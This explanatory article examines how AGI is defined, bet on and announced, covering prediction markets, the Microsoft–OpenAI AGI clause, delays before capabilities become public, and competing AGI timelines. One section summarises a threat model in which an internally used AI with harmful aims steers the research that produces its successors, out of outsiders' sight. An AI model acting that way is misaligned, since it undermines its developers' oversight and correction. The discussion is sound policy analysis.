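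Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

### Betting on an announcement

Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events, has a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. A winning share pays one dollar, so a price of 12 cents means traders give the event roughly a 12 per cent chance.

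ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules of a market that resolves to "Yes" if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by 31 December 2026. The main source for deciding the outcome is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

The rules do not define AGI or require evidence for the claim, so an unjustified claim from OpenAI would resolve the market to "Yes". The market would resolve to "No" if the company built a system that met every definition in the literature but did not call it AGI.

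Traders have thought an announcement unlikely. In an article apparently from late 2025, The Information reported that traders on Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 per cent chance of announcing AGI in the following year. On 3 June 2026 the price on Polymarket was 12 per cent.

Traders were slightly more optimistic than that price suggests, because less than seven months remained. If an announcement had been equally likely in every month, a chance of 11 to 15 per cent for the whole year would have fallen to about 7 to 9 per cent by June. However, people had traded only about $78,000 in this market since it opened, and one or two determined traders can move the price in a market that small.

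At about the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that the recorded date for weak AGI would be no later than 11 November 2026. The two figures are compatible because another company might build the first qualifying system, or OpenAI might build it and avoid the term. A low price on an announcement can mean that traders doubt the technology or that they expect the company to be careful with its words, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

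Both prices also date from before Astra's launch, so they are no guide to how traders interpreted Brockman's remarks.

### Did OpenAI announce AGI?

A trader who had bet on "Yes" would have a reasonable case that Brockman's remarks counted as an announcement. Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed an official briefing about a new product with "Welcome to the AGI era," and the rules don't require an announcement to be formal. Some of the press also treated his remarks as a declaration. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he told journalists Astra qualified as AGI.

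The case for "No" seems stronger on a close reading of the remarks. Saying that a belief is "not unreasonable" is weaker than asserting it, and a personal opinion is different from a company's position. Brockman didn't announce AGI when somebody asked him directly. He was also unsure whether the AGI label belonged to Astra or to a model before or after it, which would be odd if he were announcing that his company had created AGI.

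Huang's post is irrelevant to this market because he does not represent OpenAI. Even a market that accepted an announcement from any company would be hard to resolve using his post, because he claimed that a customer had built AGI with Nvidia's chips, not that Nvidia had.

Three months before the launch, ClearMarket gave the rules a C for clarity, partly because they name more than one source and do not explain what happens if the sources conflict. In September the sources did conflict, at least in emphasis. Axios wrote that Astra "could eventually be seen" as the arrival of AGI, while The Next Web's headline reported Brockman as saying that it had arrived.

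### Who settles a disputed bet

Who would settle a dispute over Brockman's remarks depends on the platform. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, explains that a Kalshi employee decides whether events meet the written criteria. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote by staking their coins on an answer, and voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners.

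This gives each voter a reason to choose the answer they expect most others to choose. That is usually the true answer, because the truth is easiest for strangers to coordinate on. The system works less well when a question depends on a vague word. Traders once bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations at first declined to call a suit, though some later did. The voters changed sides several times before settling on "No".

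"AGI" is a much vaguer word than "suit". If UMA holders had to rule on Brockman's remarks, they could not look up whether Astra was AGI, and the rules would not require them to. They would probably look at the headlines or at any recommendation from Polymarket, which voters almost always follow.

Voters have also reached a plainly wrong answer. One March, traders who had bet that Ukraine and the United States would agree a mineral deal asked for a ruling when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. A Polymarket employee recommended "No" with two minutes left, saw that the vote was going the other way, and changed the recommendation. The final vote was 99 per cent for "Yes", although the two countries had not agreed a deal. According to the column, this was the only real breakdown among the disputes it describes, and the platforms handled the others about as well as they could.

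Kalshi's staff can act faster and more consistently, but they may apply a rule literally. Kalshi promised to settle a market on the Oscars' television audience when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published one number within minutes and a higher, corrected number the next day. Kalshi used the first number. By the same logic, an early headline that OpenAI had declared AGI might count even if the company clarified its position a day later.

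Another problem is that the speaker controls the outcome. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading a list of words because people had bet on whether he would say them. He later described this as trolling. An OpenAI executive could likewise settle the AGI market with one sentence, without any change to the technology.

Employees may also know in advance what a launch announcement will say. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Such bets are unfair to other traders, but they would tend to make the price a more accurate forecast of what the company will announce, without making it a better forecast of AGI.

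### What investors did

Stock markets were closed for a public holiday on the Monday after Huang's post. On Tuesday, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15 per cent, and those of SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose 2 per cent. Nvidia's own shares fell 2 per cent. Luria thought investors were rewarding the companies most dependent on OpenAI, because Astra had put it back in the lead for the first time in about a year. Investors could have made that judgement about competition between AI companies without any view on AGI.

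Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that share prices are a poor guide to AGI. If AI makes the economy grow faster, it should also raise interest rates, and higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today. News of genuine AGI could therefore lower Nvidia's share price. Halperin prefers to watch real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about one point.

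Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, but Roytburg reports that Astra added very little. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds have fallen by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

Bond investors therefore do not seem to have concluded in September that explosive growth was near. But explosive growth would require far more than weak AGI, since a system could pass all four Metaculus tests without noticeably raising a country's growth rate. Although calm bond markets are good evidence against an imminent economic transformation, they provide almost no evidence about whether Astra meets the Metaculus criteria.

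### Waiting for experts to agree

Manifold's play-money market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was based on the Metaculus question but used expert opinion instead of the four tests. It would resolve to "Yes" if weak AGI had been achieved by then and industry experts agreed that it had. At one point before the deadline, traders gave this a 29 per cent chance.

The market's creator, Victor Li, was also its judge. He said in the comments that he would resolve it to "Yes" if he believed a system qualified and "a majority of industry experts" agreed. He admitted this was vague and promised to use common sense. One trader asked whether the market could resolve to "Yes" if nobody had attempted the Loebner test but experts thought a model would pass it. Li repeated his general rule, which suggests that it could.

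Li had bet "No" in his own market, which gave him a conflict of interest as its judge. He expected weak AGI to exist by the deadline but doubted that industry experts would recognise it. In effect, he was forecasting two dates, one for the ability and a later one for agreement about it, and betting that the deadline would fall between them.

Under this rule, the correct answer at the end of 2025 was very probably "No". Nine months later, a far stronger model was available, but experts still did not agree. Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", though he found the models astounding. He described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6 as it moved his playlists from one music service to another. GPT-5.6 is an older model, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

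Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October 2026, reports warnings from independent researchers and AI test designers that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its prompts and did not demonstrate general intelligence. The research firm Forrester, however, accepts in its analysis that AGI has arrived and calls it "just barely competent".

These people disagree partly because they apply different standards, and Marcus himself has used two. He helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult. When he replied to Huang, he instead cited ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage had agreed that completing at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

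The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester complains that several are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The complaint about difficulty is fair for the screenplay, since almost no well-educated adult could write one that good. But Marcus and Brundage chose the tasks well before Astra existed, which makes the accusation less fair to Marcus.

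A survey of experts would not remove this problem, because the result could depend on who was invited. Suppose that 100 researchers watched Astra work for a week and agreed on what it could and couldn't do. If 55 of them understood AGI as skill at most desk work and 45 as the ability to do any job, a majority might declare that AGI had arrived. Inviting ten fewer people from the first group and ten more from the second would have reversed the verdict.

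Metaculus's own panel avoids part of this difficulty because it decides only whether the written criteria have been met. Its members can disagree about what AGI means and still agree that a model scored above 600 on the SAT.

### AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. It had to use many because, as it points out, there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

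One proposal, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Nilsson test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and the Lovelace test requires it to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.

For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra probably converses at least as well as its predecessors, so the older evidence is reasonable support for the claim about the imitation game, but this is still an inference from tests of other systems. According to the comparison, nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several other aspects of general intelligence.

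The available results for Astra are uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The percentages are not comparable because the tests differ in difficulty, and a low score on a very hard test does not necessarily mean that a model is below human level. Still, the uneven results make it difficult to summarise Astra with a single yes or no.

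AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other models. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said an unreleased, more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. Counting both achievements as Astra's would repeat the mistake made in the tally that combined GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 into one imaginary system.

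The comparison is more useful than a poll because readers can see which evidence exists and apply their own standard. But it could not settle a forecasting question, because readers would still have to decide how many tests a system must pass, and which ones.

### A judge named in a contract

Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial reason to decide who could declare AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but those rights were not meant to cover AGI. The table summarises how the two companies dealt with this, based on *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

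| Date | How the companies treated AGI |
| --- | --- |
| July 2019 | OpenAI says that it intends to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft |
| 2023 | An undisclosed agreement reportedly counts AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can earn about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
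| February 2026 | The companies say that the definition and the process remain the same |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technological progress |

The 2023 definition was at least measurable, since accountants can estimate profits, but it had little to do with intelligence. A system with a billion paying customers might have met it without being very intelligent, and a brilliant system might not have met it if OpenAI had given it away.

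Microsoft (2025) announced the panel and the terms that depended on its decision. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so Microsoft would lose less from a declaration than under the original arrangement.

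In some ways this was the most serious of the three routes. The panel was supposed to be independent of both companies, and so much money was at stake that each side would have had good reason to produce evidence and challenge the other's. UMA voters have no comparable process, and neither did Li.

However, the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, no matter how capable the company's models were. The announcement also did not name the panel's members, explain how the companies would choose them or publish the definition the panel would apply. If the definition was still the $100 billion one, a verdict would have shown the public how much OpenAI could earn, but little about its technology.

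The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's answer at the September briefing supports that conclusion.

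By the time Astra launched, then, no one was appointed to judge a declaration of AGI any longer. If OpenAI had released the model in March, Brockman's closing words might have started a legal process, and he would presumably have chosen them more carefully.

### Reasons to declare early, late or vaguely

The end of the clause changed how much a declaration from OpenAI counts as evidence. While the panel existed, verified AGI would have freed the company from sharing revenue with Microsoft, so it had a strong incentive to declare early. But it would also have had to persuade independent experts, and a failed attempt would have been embarrassing. Since April, OpenAI has had neither that incentive nor the need to persuade a panel. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI risked nothing by using it.

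He then mentions that it could lose public goodwill. Many people already resent or fear AI, and telling them that AGI is here while their computers still can't manage simple errands may add to the backlash. A company that announces it has AGI can also expect harder questions about safety. OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for slowdowns that same weekend, a message that would be hard to combine with a triumphant announcement.

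A vague statement can give a company most of the publicity of declaring AGI while avoiding most of the drawbacks. Brockman's wording gave newspapers a headline, and OpenAI can still truthfully say that it never formally declared AGI. Companies may well do this again, which would make announcement markets hard to settle just when people most want an answer.

Huang's incentives are simpler, because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and his post promised hundreds of thousands more. TechSpot wrote that on both occasions in 2026 he sounded as if he were "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". He would have benefited from making the same claim whether or not it was true, so it should not change anyone's estimate by much. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, however, and he knows a great deal about the industry.

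Huang's record also shows that, without fixed criteria, the arrival of AGI can be given more than one date. A forecaster who accepted his word would have to record it in March 2026, based on a podcast, and again in September.

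## How long can a capability exist before the public knows of it?

OpenAI had already spent six days training a more capable model when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It told the public about that model on 8 September, after people had spent the weekend arguing about whether Astra was AGI.

Forecasts of weak AGI predict when it will be publicly recognised, so they depend on how long a capability can exist before the public knows of it. Where both dates are known, this gap has ranged from a few days to about seven months. Recognition can take longer than the period of secrecy, because a system that anyone can use may still go untested.

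### From ability to recognition

Between the day a system acquires an ability and the day people accept that it has it, the developer has to discover the ability and decide to tell the public. Someone then has to run the required tests, and someone has to judge the results. If A is the date of the achievement and R the date of recognition, then:

R = A + d + w + t + j

Here d is the time the developer takes to discover the ability, w the time it withholds the news, t the wait for the tests and j the time needed for a judgement. The disclosure delay is d + w.

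Suppose a model first becomes able to pass all four weak AGI tests on 1 March 2030. The ranges below are invented.

| Stage | Length of stage | Months since the achievement | Stage ends between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer discovers the ability | 0 to 3 months | 0 to 3 | 1 March and 1 June 2030 |
| The developer withholds the news | 1 to 6 months | 1 to 9 | 1 April and 1 December 2030 |
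| Someone runs the four tests | 2 to 12 months | 3 to 21 | 1 June 2030 and 1 December 2031 |
| A panel rules | 1 to 4 months | 4 to 25 | 1 July 2030 and 1 April 2032 |

The total would be as short as 4 months only if every stage went as fast as possible, and as long as 25 only if every stage went as slowly as possible. If the delays are independent and every length within a range is equally likely, the total averages 14.5 months and has an 80% chance of being between about 10 and 19 months. But the delays may well be linked, since a secretive company might both postpone its announcement and refuse outsiders the access they need for testing. Such a link would make very long totals more common.

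Metaculus would record the date of the first public report of the system and its capabilities, not the date of the ruling, so the time the panel takes to rule wouldn't affect the recorded date. If the company's announcement was detailed enough, that date would be between April and December 2030. If the announcement was too vague, and an outside laboratory's test results were the first adequate report, the date could be as late as December 2031. In this example, the wait for testing can therefore delay the recorded date by up to a year.

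Some of the delays can also disappear. If the company's engineers run all four tests before the announcement, nobody has to wait for them afterwards. If users of a released model discover the ability first, w is zero.

### Abilities that nobody has noticed

In early March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Knuth mentions that Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier. The model could presumably have solved the problem on the day of its release if someone had asked it to.

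Developers overlook abilities too. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture from 1859 about the points where a particular function equals zero. The model did not prove it, but unexpectedly improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of those points that obey the conjecture. According to Anthropic, the model at first expressed doubt about its result and needed encouraging prompts. An employee who expected less might never have made the request, or might have given up after the first reply.

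OpenAI also needed prompting to test its new model on famous open problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that staff heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a well-known set of mathematical questions, had been solved. They then tried the model on all those still open. The rumours turned out to be about a result on a related set of equations, but the model solved Navier–Stokes within days.

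An ability can also stay hidden because it is expensive to test. The group of agents that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 members working at once and used about 130 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on that problem. A company might own a model for months without spending that much on a problem it expects the model to fail.

The weak AGI tests are far cheaper, but a developer has little reason to try them because exploring 24 rooms in an old video game doesn't help sell a model. Joey Krug tried Astra on the game, but a similar ability in an earlier model could have gone unnoticed if nobody had connected that model to the game. The ability might also have appeared only with the right software, as Astra's highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

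People can still be discovering what a model can do months after its announcement. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Sixteen weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with it. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very common method of encryption. Neither affected systems in use. The researchers probably spent some of the 16 weeks on research and writing, so 16 weeks is an upper limit on how long the ability went unnoticed after the announcement.

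### Delays with known dates

Few developers publish the date they first had a capability, so the table uses the nearest date available. This might be the end of training, the start of internal use or the day of a particular discovery.

| Case | Clock starts | First official public report | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Contest held, 15 and 16 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 3 to 4 days |
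| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use begins, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Training begins, 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Agents find it, 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 3 days |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | Model finds it, 16 October 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 11 days |

OpenAI spent much of the seven months before GPT-4's release on safety testing and further training, so the model it released was not quite the one it had in August 2022. Some outsiders saw the model early, including Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. He later wrote that in September 2022 he had watched it correctly answer 59 out of 60 multiple-choice questions from a biology exam. Members of the public then used GPT-4 without knowing it, through a chatbot that Microsoft launched in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023.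 Microsoft confirmed only on 14 March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4.

A company can announce a capability months before it plans to release it. Within days of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* gives its score as 35 out of 42. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics "for many months", according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

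The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reported that OpenAI was preparing an improved version of the model, which was still unreleased. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at the company, explained that public releases now need a high level of polish. In late November 2025, about four months after the contest, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a freely downloadable model that had achieved a gold-level score. The public can thus get a capability from a rival before the company that first announced it releases its own model.

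Mythos Preview reached the public in stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model was very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's computer systems. Internal use began on 24 February.

The news leaked thirty days later. Fortune (2026) found descriptions of the model in a data store that Anthropic had accidentally left public, and the company confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet with selected customers. The store contained a draft blog post, so Anthropic was probably already planning to announce the model, and the leak brought the news forward by 12 days.

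On 7 April Anthropic published the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but did not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Many of the partners had already had access for several weeks.

The wider public got access to comparable abilities on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Fable 5 was a different model from the earlier Mythos. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, explains that Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers that block dangerous uses of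 Fable 5, and that Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of customers.

The public could therefore read a detailed report on Mythos Preview six weeks after its first internal use, but did not get a model of that class until 15 weeks after. The weak AGI question depends on the shorter delay. Anyone who could show from the system card that Mythos Preview met the four criteria could have argued for 7 April as the recorded date, even though most people could not use the model.

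Discoveries tend to become public faster than models do. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced the result two days later. The 3-SAT algorithm took a little longer to come out. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, and the new algorithm solves it much faster than most experts had thought possible. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

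These cases probably make delays look shorter than they usually are. Companies that are proud of their speed have good reason to publish their dates, and abilities that companies are still hiding can't appear in the table. Some rows also measure the delay from too late a date. Mythos Preview may have had most of its abilities before 24 February, and the 3-SAT paper does not give a date for the model that found the algorithm. GPT-4 is the exception, because its delay is measured from before OpenAI had finished improving it.

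### A finding announced without its content

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, the models or their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long passed between discovery and announcement.

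The US government learned of the weaknesses well before the public. The companies reported them promptly and then consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The government mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, three days before the joint statement.

Suppose a company made a similar announcement about weak AGI, saying that an unreleased model met all four criteria but refusing to describe the model or publish any transcripts. The Metaculus question accepts a "confident credible statement" from developers, so the day of the announcement could become the recorded date. The panel would have to decide whether the statement was credible without seeing the evidence. One company acting alone is much harder to believe than two rival companies reporting the same kind of discovery with a government's backing.

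When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, many of the software flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the company published a cryptographic hash of the details of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it reveals nothing useful about the text. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the details existed in April. A company could use the same method to show when it had a private weak AGI result, but Metaculus would probably not count the hash as a public report because it wouldn't describe the result.

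### Why companies tell and why they wait

Companies have a financial reason to disclose new capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to convince investors that their businesses were growing quickly while reassuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Disclosing an impressive result helps convince investors even if the model that produced it is not for sale.

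Competition for credit also speeds up publication, because a researcher who thinks a rival is about to publish can lose the credit by waiting even a week. After the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI believed from the rumours that an Anthropic employee and a mathematician had solved the same problem, so it contacted them and offered to publish at the same time. They had solved a different problem. According to the 3-SAT paper, OpenAI had independently reported a similar result.

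OpenAI said it also announced the Navier–Stokes result to inform the world about the pace of progress and what to expect from future models. This reason may have been sincere, but the announcement was also excellent publicity.

Security is the strongest reason to wait. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals with the same model could have found those flaws before anyone repaired them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to hold the model back, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

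Competition can give companies a reason to keep a capability secret as well as to develop it quickly. Rivals learn from a published result that something is possible, and sometimes how to do it. A company that keeps its best system to itself can use it to speed up its own research without giving competitors the same help.

Most of these are stronger reasons to withhold a model or the details of a discovery than to hide a model's existence. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but published a detailed report on it, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes model while still training it. Even the cryptography findings became public in outline. The weak AGI question requires only a public report, so a forecaster who assumed that a dangerous model would stay unreleased for a year should not add a year to the recorded date.

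The four tests are also harmless, with the possible exception of the conversation test. A government might ask a company to keep quiet about breaking encryption, but it has no obvious reason to suppress an SAT score. The greater risk is that a company withholds everything about a model because of some other ability, including its results on the four tests.

### Systems that companies use only internally

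*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, predicts that the most advanced systems will exist inside companies first, and perhaps only there. Skilled AI researchers are among the companies' scarcest resources, so a system that can do some of their work will help its owner build a better system, which can do more of the work, and so on. Keeping the system private also protects it from competitors and outside oversight.

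The report describes two main dangers: a system with harmful aims could influence the research that produces its successors, or a small group could gain great power without outsiders noticing. It found that rules for internal use were largely absent. The evaluation organisation METR similarly argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before its public release is too late to catch harm from theft or from misuse inside the company.

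Events in 2026 support the first half of Apollo's prediction better than the second. Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models stronger than their public ones, but they disclosed several of them within weeks. They may also have had other systems that they never mentioned. Disclosure delays will hide more if progress speeds up. If a company's research moved twice as fast, a three-month delay would conceal about as much progress as a six-month delay does now.

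This danger seems modest for weak AGI. Public models can already do much of what the four tests require, so a company would gain little by hiding a model that could do the rest. Apollo's argument matters more for forecasts of much stronger systems, because a company could gain far more by hiding one.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers some internal systems. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from the internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

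The public cannot read the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others. SB 53 could therefore help officials learn of a powerful internal system sooner without changing when the public does.

The European Union's AI Act depends even more on release. Its main duties for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the EU market, and the act exempts research and development before that point. However, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the act's threshold for "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this threshold. The Commission could therefore, in principle, hear of such a model before its training ends.

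It is less clear whether this covers a model that never leaves the company. The act's introductory text suggests that a model can be exempt if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might struggle to claim that exemption if it used its best model to improve products it sold in Europe.

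Neither law requires a company to disclose whether its model can pass a Turing test or play an Atari game. A regulator could know a great deal about the risk of a cyberattack from an internal system without knowing whether the system qualified as weak AGI.

### Which delays can forecasters estimate?

The wait for a test is the easiest to measure because a model's release and its test results are both public. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and Jones and Bergen published their first Turing test results for it on 31 March. Krug's video of Astra appeared in the same month as the model. Individual tests can therefore follow a release quickly when somebody is interested in running them.

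No one appears to have run all four tests on a single system. By 5 December 2026, Astra had been available for about three months without a known attempt. Forecasters can therefore put a minimum of about three months on the delay between Astra becoming available and such an attempt, but they can't set a maximum.

Forecasters who ignore unfinished waits tend to underestimate how long testing takes. Suppose one model waited two months for a full set of tests, another waited four, and a third has waited six months so far without one. Averaging only the finished waits gives three months, which is too optimistic. If the chance of a test is the same every month, a better estimate divides all the months of waiting by the number of completed tests: (2 + 4 + 6) / 2 = 6 months. The real question has no completed tests, so the formula gives no answer and forecasters have to rely on judgement.

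How long a developer withholds news is harder to estimate. System cards sometimes include the date when training ended or internal use began, and those dates suggest a typical delay of weeks or months for a new model. But the sample is tiny and excludes everything that companies have kept secret. The longest delay in the table, seven months, is less than a fifth of the width of Metaculus's interquartile range in July 2026, which was about 37 months.

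Forecasters can say very little about how long developers take to discover an ability, because there is usually no record of when it first appeared. Later experiments on an old model can sometimes help. If researchers showed in 2027 that a model from early 2026 could explore all 24 rooms, they would know the ability had existed for at least a year. Such experiments require access to the model, and OpenAI had already deprecated GPT-4.5 when Jones and Bergen ran their longer experiment.

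How long it takes to judge a result depends on the kind of result. A computer can check a Lean proof within hours, but the weak AGI panel has no deadline and no known ruling to guide forecasters.

Metaculus's median is already a forecast of the public date, so subtracting the disclosure delay gives an estimate of when the ability will first exist. With a median of 3 September 2027 and a disclosure delay of one to seven months, that would be roughly February to August 2027. The estimate would be earlier still if forecasters also expected to wait for outside tests before any adequate report appeared.

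## How do these dates compare with other AGI forecasts, and how reliable are they?

The Metaculus median of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI is earlier than most published dates for AGI. Other forecasts made since 2023 range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and many were also predicting different events.

### Dates from 2027 to 2116

The Metaculus page that gave this date for weak AGI also gave 8 November 2030 for general AI, which has to meet a more demanding standard that includes assembling a model car. The interquartile range for that forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

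In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute collected these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026 in the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers.

Under the panel's strict definition of AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so this is a forecast of recognition too.

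The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing on this before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Allowing for that, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 62.5 = 50. The conditional forecast was 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. The same correction would barely change the weak AGI date, because Metaculus forecasters gave only about a 2 per cent chance of it falling after 2200.

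The research project AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts defines this more strictly than many writers do, as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Its latest survey, from 2024, is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the dates moved earlier again.

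The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, predicts the automation of particular kinds of work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

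The shortest forecast reads only "AGI 2027", with no definition or probability. It is one of nine predictions listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which come from an annual review of the field published on 8 October. Most of the others describe a fairly specific event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents.

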